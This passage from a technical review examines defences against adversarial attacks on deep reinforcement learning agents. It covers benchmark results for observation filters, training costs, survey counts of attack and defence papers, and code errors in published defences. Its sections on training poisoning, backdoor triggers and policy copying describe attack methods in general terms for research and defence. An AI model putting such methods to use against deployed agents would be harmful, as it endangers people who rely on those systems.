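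Whether such a loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. The full BARPO method has a higher average return on Ant than ordinary PPO once more than about 6% of episodes are under the worst of these attacks. For the max-min agent, the threshold is 44%. Attackers tuned to each agent might lower all of the attacked returns further and change these figures.

### Filters that do more harm than the attack

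A filter in front of a trained agent leaves the policy unchanged, but it can still lower the clean return by distorting true observations. The RoAd-RL benchmark (Mohan and colleagues, June 2026) gives an idea of how often this happens. They trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents to land a spacecraft in LunarLander and to drive in Highway, a traffic simulation. They combined these six agents with four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defence conditions (including no defence). Each of the 192 combinations ran for 600 episodes, spread over five attack budgets from 0 to 0.05.

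The benchmark measures the area under the curve of return against attack budget, divided by the same area for the agent with no attack or defence:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\int_0^{0.05} R(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon}{0.05\; R_{\text{clean}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as an undefended agent that nobody attacked. The score can hide a collapse at the largest budget. For example, an agent whose return falls steadily from 200 to 100 as the budget rises scores 0.75, and so does an agent whose return stays at 200 up to a budget of 0.025 and then falls steadily to 0.

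The next table gives scores under PGD. The moving average covers the last three observations, and rounding sets each reading to one of 16 levels. Outlier clipping limits unusual readings, and the detector replaces a suspicious observation with the last one it accepted.

| Agent | No defence | Moving average | Added noise | Rounding | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.804 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
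| LunarLander, SAC | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.556 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.004 | 0.530 | 1.003 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

The moving average recovered much of the SAC agent's loss in LunarLander, but the detector turned the DQN agent's mild loss into a severe one. That agent's best average in training was 273, so a score of −2 corresponds to a return of roughly −550.

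Rounding may do harm because it is coarse. If a reading runs from −1 to 1, its 16 levels are 0.13 apart, so rounding can change it by almost 0.07, which is more than the largest attack budget.

On Highway, attacks did almost nothing to the undefended SAC agent, so its lower scores in the other columns come almost entirely from the defences. Smoothing with a moving average cut its score from about 1.0 to about 0.54, averaged over the three attacks. This is hard to reconcile with Mohan and colleagues' description of smoothing as consistently strong. With the PPO agents excluded, smoothing raised the score in 6 of 12 comparisons and lowered it in the other 6. Only one of the gains was larger than 0.04, while the Highway SAC agent lost about 0.46 under every attack.

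Mohan and colleagues suggest that defences with a memory distort observations in ways that especially disrupt agents with continuous actions. One such distortion is delay. If a car's position is 10, 12 and then 14 in successive steps, the moving average is 12, which is one step out of date. But smoothing didn't hurt the SAC agent in LunarLander, which also has continuous actions. This was true even under FGSM, an attack that did that agent little harm. The effect of a delay must therefore also depend on the task.

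The PPO agents provide little evidence. The LunarLander agent had barely learned to land, and attacks appeared to improve its play, with scores of up to 1.47. The Highway agent scored 1.000 in every comparison, which suggests that changes to its observations hardly affected its actions.

The attacks were also static, because the program computed them on the policy alone and applied the filter afterwards. An adaptive attacker might remove some of the gains from smoothing, but the harm the filters did to the Highway agent doesn't depend on a strong attacker.

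### Training time and the time for each decision

Most training defences roughly double the computing time. Andam and colleagues timed how long agents on HalfCheetah spent collecting experience and how long they spent updating their networks. The times in the table are scaled so that the total for ordinary PPO is 1, and small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

| Training | Collecting experience | Updating networks | Total |
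|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Advis | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| SA regularisation | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| RADIAL | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| WocaR-RL | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| ATLA | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

Regularisation mainly slows the updates, because the program has to calculate bounds or search for bad observations. ATLA takes about three times as long as ordinary PPO to collect experience and about twice as long to update the networks, since it trains an attacker as well as the agent. PA-ATLA spends most of its time collecting experience, presumably because its attacker has to compute a gradient at every step.

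The setup can affect how long a run takes as much as the defence does. With five parallel copies of the environment and larger batches than in the run shown here, Advis took 0.7 times as long as ordinary PPO with two copies.

Li, Lv and colleagues also report that training with BARPO takes about twice as long as with ordinary PPO. BARPO took 2 hours on the three smaller robots and 9 on Ant. For Atari agents, Li, Zhang and colleagues measured 12 hours for RADIAL, 14 for CAR-DQN, 20 for WocaR-RL and 27 for SA regularisation. In the earlier comparison by Liang and colleagues, WocaR-RL took only one hour longer than RADIAL, so these rankings probably depend on the code as well as the method.

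After training, regularised agents usually need no more computation per decision than ordinary ones. The maximin rule sharply lowered the clean return on the small grid, and it also adds computation to every decision. Venkatesh and colleagues measured the largest increase in computation time on CartPole, from 0.034 to 1.14 milliseconds.

The increase depends on how many possible states the agent compares. On CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues used two values for each of the four readings, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations. The same scheme would need 2,048 combinations for Hopper's 11 readings and 131,072 for HalfCheetah's 17. Bounds on the network's output avoid this growth because one calculation covers every state in the range, but loose bounds can make the agent choose the wrong action.

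A robot that makes 50 decisions a second has 20 milliseconds for each, so it can easily spare one millisecond. But at 1.1 extra milliseconds per decision, the defence uses an extra hour of computing time after about 3.3 million decisions, or 18 hours of operation. That is already comparable to BARPO's one-time extra training time on the smaller robots.

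## Are countermeasures under-studied, and why?

A common claim is that researchers have published many attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents and few countermeasures. Early surveys complained more broadly about the shortage of research on these agents' security. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, called it "sparse and sporadic" and contrasted it with the extensive research on other kinds of machine learning. The first reports on the subject had appeared less than two years earlier, one of them their own. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew the same contrast.

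Both introductions compare reinforcement learning with the rest of machine learning. They do not show that defences are less studied than attacks, since a young field can have too little research on both. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) come closer to that narrower claim in *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning*, where they set out to survey attacks comprehensively but promised only a brief introduction to the main defences.

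The complaint that countermeasures are under-studied has outlasted the conditions that prompted it. In 2025, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still described security research in the field as "comparatively limited" and stated that no comprehensive review of attacks and adversarial training existed, although at least five earlier surveys had covered both attacks and defences in reinforcement learning. By contrast, Mohan and colleagues called defences "extensively studied" in June 2026. Neither introduction gives a count to support its claim.

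### A count from one survey

The revised version of *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) surveys 86 studies and classifies attack and defence papers in two parallel tables, so the papers of each kind can be counted. The figures below come from those tables and their labels, with each paper counted once per table even if it fills several rows. The driving figures come from a separate table of attacks and from the text on defences. Apart from the second and third rows, the categories below overlap.

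| Subject | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 36 |
| Tampering with training | 16 | 5 |
| Everything else | 30 | 31 |
| Backdoors planted during training | 5 | 1 |
| Steering the agent to a chosen state | 9 | 3 |
| Systems with several learning agents | 10 | 5 |
| Copying the agent's policy | 1 | 0 |
| Tests on driving tasks | 13 | 2 |

There are ten more attack papers than defence papers, and papers on tampering with training account for the whole difference. The numbers are almost equal for all other attacks. Of the 36 defence papers, 23 are labelled as covering altered observations.

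The totals depend heavily on which papers the survey includes. Its defence table omits seven defences published between 2021 and 2024: PA-ATLA, policy smoothing, WocaR-RL, the detector and denoiser of Xiong and colleagues, DMBP, the belief-enriched agent and CAR-DQN. Adding them would raise the defence total to 43. The attack table also omits some attacks, such as those on KataGo.

Some papers also belong in both the attack and defence categories. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper introduced both the Robust Sarsa attack and SA regularisation, but the survey lists it only as a defence. The survey's labels also contain mistakes, such as listing Kos and Song's Pong agent as a multi-agent system in one table and a single agent in the other. The count above treats it as a single agent.

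A difference of ten papers could therefore easily disappear in another survey. The gaps of 16 to 5 for tampering with training and 13 to 2 for driving are harder to attribute to selection. A single survey's count also can't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk since 2018.

### Tampering with training

An attacker can poison training by changing the rewards, observations or environment from which the agent learns. The aim may be to stop the agent from learning its task or to teach it a policy the attacker chose. A subtler form of poisoning plants a backdoor, so that the agent behaves normally until it meets a trigger. For example, a car might drive correctly except when a stop sign has a yellow sticker on it. One attack in the survey by Demontis and colleagues needed to alter only 10% to 20% of the training samples and used trigger patterns that can also arise in ordinary operation.

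One of the five defences corrects for false rewards by estimating how often each true reward arrives as a different one. Suppose, as an invented example, that every true reward is 0 or 1 and the attacker flips 20% of them at random. A true 1 then arrives as 0.8 on average and a true 0 as 0.2. The agent can replace each received reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - 0.2}{0.6}$$

so that a received 1 counts as 1.33 and a received 0 as −0.33. The averages are then exactly 1 and 0 again, and the agent can learn the right values, although more slowly because the corrected rewards vary more.

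This works if the flips are random. An attacker who flips every reward in one important state and none elsewhere may produce the same overall flip rate, but a true reward of 1 in that state always arrives as 0, and the correction turns it into −0.33. Demontis and colleagues describe a similar attack, which occasionally reverses the sign of the reward when the environment reaches a chosen state.

Another defence checks the rewards against outside information that the attacker can't alter. A third has the agent choose at random among states with high rewards instead of always pursuing the highest. This limits how much an attacker can gain by making one bad state look extremely attractive, but the agent also loses some return when the rewards are true.

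The survey lists one defence against backdoors, an attempt to clean the agent after training. The paper that proposed this defence also introduced a backdoor attack for games between several agents, but it tested the defence only with a single agent. Demontis and colleagues conclude that further training on clean data has not been enough to remove backdoors.

Poisoning may have fewer defences because adversarial training, regularisation and prediction all assume that the designer has at least one reliable source of information, usually a simulator that provides true states and rewards. Poisoning can make the training signal itself false, so the agent needs another reliable source. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

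### Adversarial policies and attacks with a destination

Defences against adversarial policies, opponents that win through odd behaviour, are few and give only partial protection. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner in 2019, KataGo's developer added positions from known attacks to its training, and Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in Go. PATROL, which Peng and colleagues tested in StarCraft, was designed specifically for this threat. Demontis and colleagues therefore overstate the gap when they write that adversarial policies "remain undefended". There is no reliable count of these defences, because the survey's tables do not treat adversarial policies as a separate category.

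Behaviour-targeted attacks lead an agent to do something particular, instead of just lowering its return. The table lists nine papers on attacks of this kind that steer an agent to a chosen state. Two of the three matching defences, the adversarial training of Pattanaik and colleagues and the maximin rule of Lütjens and colleagues, were not designed for an attacker who wants the agent to reach a particular state.

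An attacker may be able to steer an agent without lowering its return. For example, a delivery robot may have two equally good routes, one of which passes a thief's door. Switching to that route doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so a defence that measures harm by lost reward doesn't count the switch as harm. RADIAL weights its penalty by how much worse the other action is, so the weight is zero when two actions are equally good. SA regularisation penalises any change in action probabilities, which seems wasteful when only the return matters but is an advantage against this attacker. A certificate that the action won't change also holds regardless of the attacker's goal. These conclusions follow from the formulas but still need to be confirmed by experiment.

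The planner that Xiong and colleagues used against their denoiser also steered the agent, but only to lower its return.

An attacker can also copy a policy by watching how the agent acts. The one attack of this kind in the survey first identifies which learning algorithm produced the agent, then trains an imitation of it. Demontis and colleagues know of no defence against such copying. This lack of a defence also matters for observation attacks, because an attacker can use a good copy as the substitute network for computing gradients.

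### Did attacks carry over more easily than defences?

The most common explanation for a shortage of defences is that researchers could take attacks from image classification almost unchanged, whereas they had to build defences into a new kind of training. The first part has good support. Huang and colleagues needed only to treat the agent's preferred action as the correct label to use FGSM, and Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that existing methods for making adversarial examples still worked on reinforcement learning agents. Demontis and colleagues trace each main type of attack back to an earlier one on classifiers:

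| Attack | First used on classifiers | First used on reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading a trained model | 2004–2005 | 2017 |
| Poisoning that prevents learning | 2012 | 2017 |
| Poisoning for chosen inputs | 2017 | 2018 |
| Backdoors | 2017 | 2020 |
| Copying a model | 2016 | 2021 |

However, the same survey describes every existing defence for these agents as an adaptation of a technique for classifiers. Adversarial training was first applied to reinforcement learning in 2017, the same year as the first attacks. Defences therefore carried over as quickly as attacks did, but they often worked badly. For example, early adversarial training performed poorly on Hopper, as did rounding sensor readings in LunarLander.

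Attacks have needed more adaptation than the explanation suggests. An attacker can spend hours altering one picture for a classifier, but may have only milliseconds to alter an agent's input before the state changes. There are too many possible states to prepare a separate change for each, so some researchers precompute a single change that works in many of them. Other attacks on classifiers, including those that slow a model down until its answer comes too late, have not been demonstrated on reinforcement learning agents.

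Another possibility is that defences follow attacks after a delay. That could explain why the survey lists only one defence against backdoors and none against copying, which are the newest attacks. But it doesn't explain why ordinary poisoning has only four defences, since poisoning dates from 2017, as observation attacks do.

### Harder to succeed, costlier to test

As in security generally, an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to protect against all of them. One clear success is therefore enough for an attack paper. Several defences that looked strong have failed against a single new attacker.

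But the difference would reduce the number of defence papers only if each defence had to withstand a wide range of attacks before publication, and many were published without doing so. Yang and Xu, for instance, tested DMBP without any gradient-based attacks. Defending against every attack is difficult, but that difficulty better explains why defences fail than why researchers might write fewer papers about them.

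The computation required for testing has a similar weakness as an explanation. A full search for the best attacker can take more than a thousand CPU-hours per agent, but researchers who could not run one evidently published with weaker tests.

Cost may matter more for driving. Demontis and colleagues found no defence that anyone had tested on a real vehicle, and they suggest that one possible reason is the price of an automated car, which is easily more than $20,000. But researchers who study attacks face the same price, and most of them have used simulators, which researchers who study defences could use too.

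The requirements a driving defence must meet are a more convincing reason for the shortage of countermeasures. The defence should use only sensors the car already has, since nobody will fit a lidar to a camera-based car just to check the cameras. It must also work with the car's other components and respond fast enough, whereas an attack paper can succeed by making one component fail. Demontis and colleagues list these requirements as obstacles but do not show that the obstacles caused the shortage.

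The two driving defences were also tested narrowly, one on a straight road and the other at an intersection with several vehicles. Both act during training, so they avoid delays while driving. According to the survey, regularisation adds no overhead in training either, but Andam and colleagues found that training took about twice as long as with ordinary PPO.

There is also a theoretical obstacle to designing defences, though it has probably influenced the kind of defence researchers look for more than the number they produce. In a state-adversarial Markov decision process, there may be no policy that is best from every state, so a designer can't simply compute the optimal defence, as one could compute an optimal policy in a small ordinary task. Zhang and colleagues published the proof of this together with a defence, and many later defences start from their model, so the result doesn't seem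 to have discouraged anyone.

### Errors that passed from one code base to the next

Researchers usually publish their code, and others build new methods on it. WocaR-RL's code builds on ATLA's, which builds on the code for SA regularisation. A single file came to contain several defences and the tests for them. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues rewrote the main methods in a new library, advrl, and reported where the earlier code differed from the published descriptions.

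The most widespread error concerns the noisy gradient search in SA regularisation. The search looks for the observation $\tilde{s}$ that changes the policy's output most. It starts from the true observation and repeats the step

$$\tilde{s}_{k+1} = \operatorname{proj}\left(\tilde{s}_k + \eta \nabla D(\tilde{s}_k) + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\beta}}\;\zeta\right)$$

where $D$ is the divergence from the clean output, $\eta$ the step size, $\zeta$ random noise and $\beta$ a setting for its strength. The function proj moves the result back within the attack budget. Without the noise, the search would never leave the true observation, where the gradient of $D$ is zero.

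The published code multiplied the noise by the step size a second time. With ten steps and a budget of 0.15, the step size is 0.015, so the noise was about 67 times too small. The program also raises the budget gradually from a tiny value, and at 1% of the final budget the noise was more than 6,000 times too small. The search then hardly left its starting point, and the penalty was close to zero even if the network was fragile. According to Andam and colleagues, all the other code bases they examined inherited the error.

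Another search, called power iteration, starts in a random direction and follows the sign of the gradient a tiny distance from the true observation. One step of it gave higher estimates than ten steps of the noisy search. Both searches' estimates were below the one from convex relaxation, which is an upper bound and may be too high.

WocaR-RL's published code differs from its theory. The worst-attack critic's estimate is supposed to cover every action an attacker could induce within the budget. The code calculated those actions for a change of 0.01 on every robot, although the attacks in the tests had budgets of 0.05 to 0.15. An attacker could therefore induce actions that the estimate did not cover, so it was not a lower bound on the return under those attacks. Andam and colleagues increased the allowed change to the full budget in their version, which is another possible reason why their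 WocaR-RL agents scored so differently from the 2022 ones.

A difference between a paper and its code isn't always a mistake, as RADIAL shows. The paper uses the worst-case action probability in the PPO loss, while the code computes the loss with the lowest, highest and current probabilities and keeps the worst result. If the lowest and highest probabilities are true bounds, both methods give the same answer, because the loss is worst at the lowest probability for a good action and at the highest for a bad one. Including the current probability therefore doesn't change the result.

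The code also combines the two losses as $\kappa L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\kappa) L_{\text{robust}}$. With $\kappa = 0.8$, this gives the robustness term a quarter of the weight of the ordinary loss. The more common form, $L_{\text{RL}} + \kappa L_{\text{robust}}$, would give it four fifths, so anyone who copies the value of $\kappa$ without the formula will train a different agent.

Old software causes a more practical problem. The earlier code depends on versions of the MuJoCo simulator that nobody maintains now, and its saved agents load only with that code. A researcher who wants to test a new attack on the agents behind a published result often has to train new ones instead, and these may not be equivalent.

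Andam and colleagues stand to benefit from these findings, since they are promoting their own library and defence, but the errors they report are specific enough for others to check. These errors are good evidence that some published results are unreliable. They are much weaker evidence for a shortage of papers, because shared code, even with mistakes in it, makes a new defence quicker to produce.

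### Benchmarks without common ground

Researchers working on image classifiers have long had shared tools. RobustBench ranks defences under a standard test, while Foolbox and CleverHans provide ready-made attacks. Mohan and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning had no benchmark as widely used. Most researchers wrote their own tests, with different attack settings, budgets and measures, so their results are hard to compare.

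Two libraries meant to solve this problem appeared in 2026, RoAd-RL in June and advrl in September. They have almost nothing in common:

| | RoAd-RL | advrl |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | Seven filters and detectors applied to a finished agent | Six training methods, including Advis |
| Attacks | FGSM, PGD and one that alters only a few inputs | Random, gradient-based and learned attacks |
| Main tests | Moon landing and motorway driving | Simulated MuJoCo robots |

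Mohan and colleagues plan to add adversarial training, certified methods and black-box attacks to their work, and Andam and colleagues intend to add new defences to theirs as they appear. For now, a designer can't use either to decide whether to retrain an agent or put a filter in front of it.

A shared library doesn't by itself make results comparable. RoAd-RL limits the change to each input separately for agents with a fixed list of actions, such as DQN, but limits the Euclidean length of the whole change for agents with continuous actions, such as SAC. The motorway task has 25 inputs, so changing each by 0.05 gives a Euclidean length of $0.05 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.25$, five times what SAC's attacker may use at the same nominal budget. DQN and SAC therefore faced attacks of different strength, which may be one reason why attacks did almost nothing to the SAC agent on the motorway.

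The lack of a benchmark is well documented, and it makes both attacks and defences hard to compare. It affects defences more because a defence paper usually has to claim an improvement over earlier defences, whereas an attack paper can show a failure without ranking its attack against others.

### Too few papers, or too few that work?

Mohan and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same literature. They describe many defences but none that works everywhere, and in their own tests several filters did more harm than the attacks. On this view, the field lacks defences that survive testing, and more papers would not change that.

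The results of Andam and colleagues support this for observation attacks. They tested six published training methods against tuned attackers, and none kept half of its clean return on all three robots, so a designer could not rely on any of them even across these fairly similar tasks. However, the test left out add-ons that help some of the older methods.

This argument doesn't apply to poisoning, copied policies or driving, because there are too few defences in those areas. A designer worried about backdoors has hardly any to test. The old complaint about missing research is still true of these areas, but no longer of small changes to observations.

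Paper counts have another drawback if testing is the main problem, because research that finds weaknesses in defences counts as work on attacks, even though defences can't improve without it. Sun and colleagues, for example, used their director-and-actor attack both to expose ATLA's weakness on Ant and to train a more robust agent.
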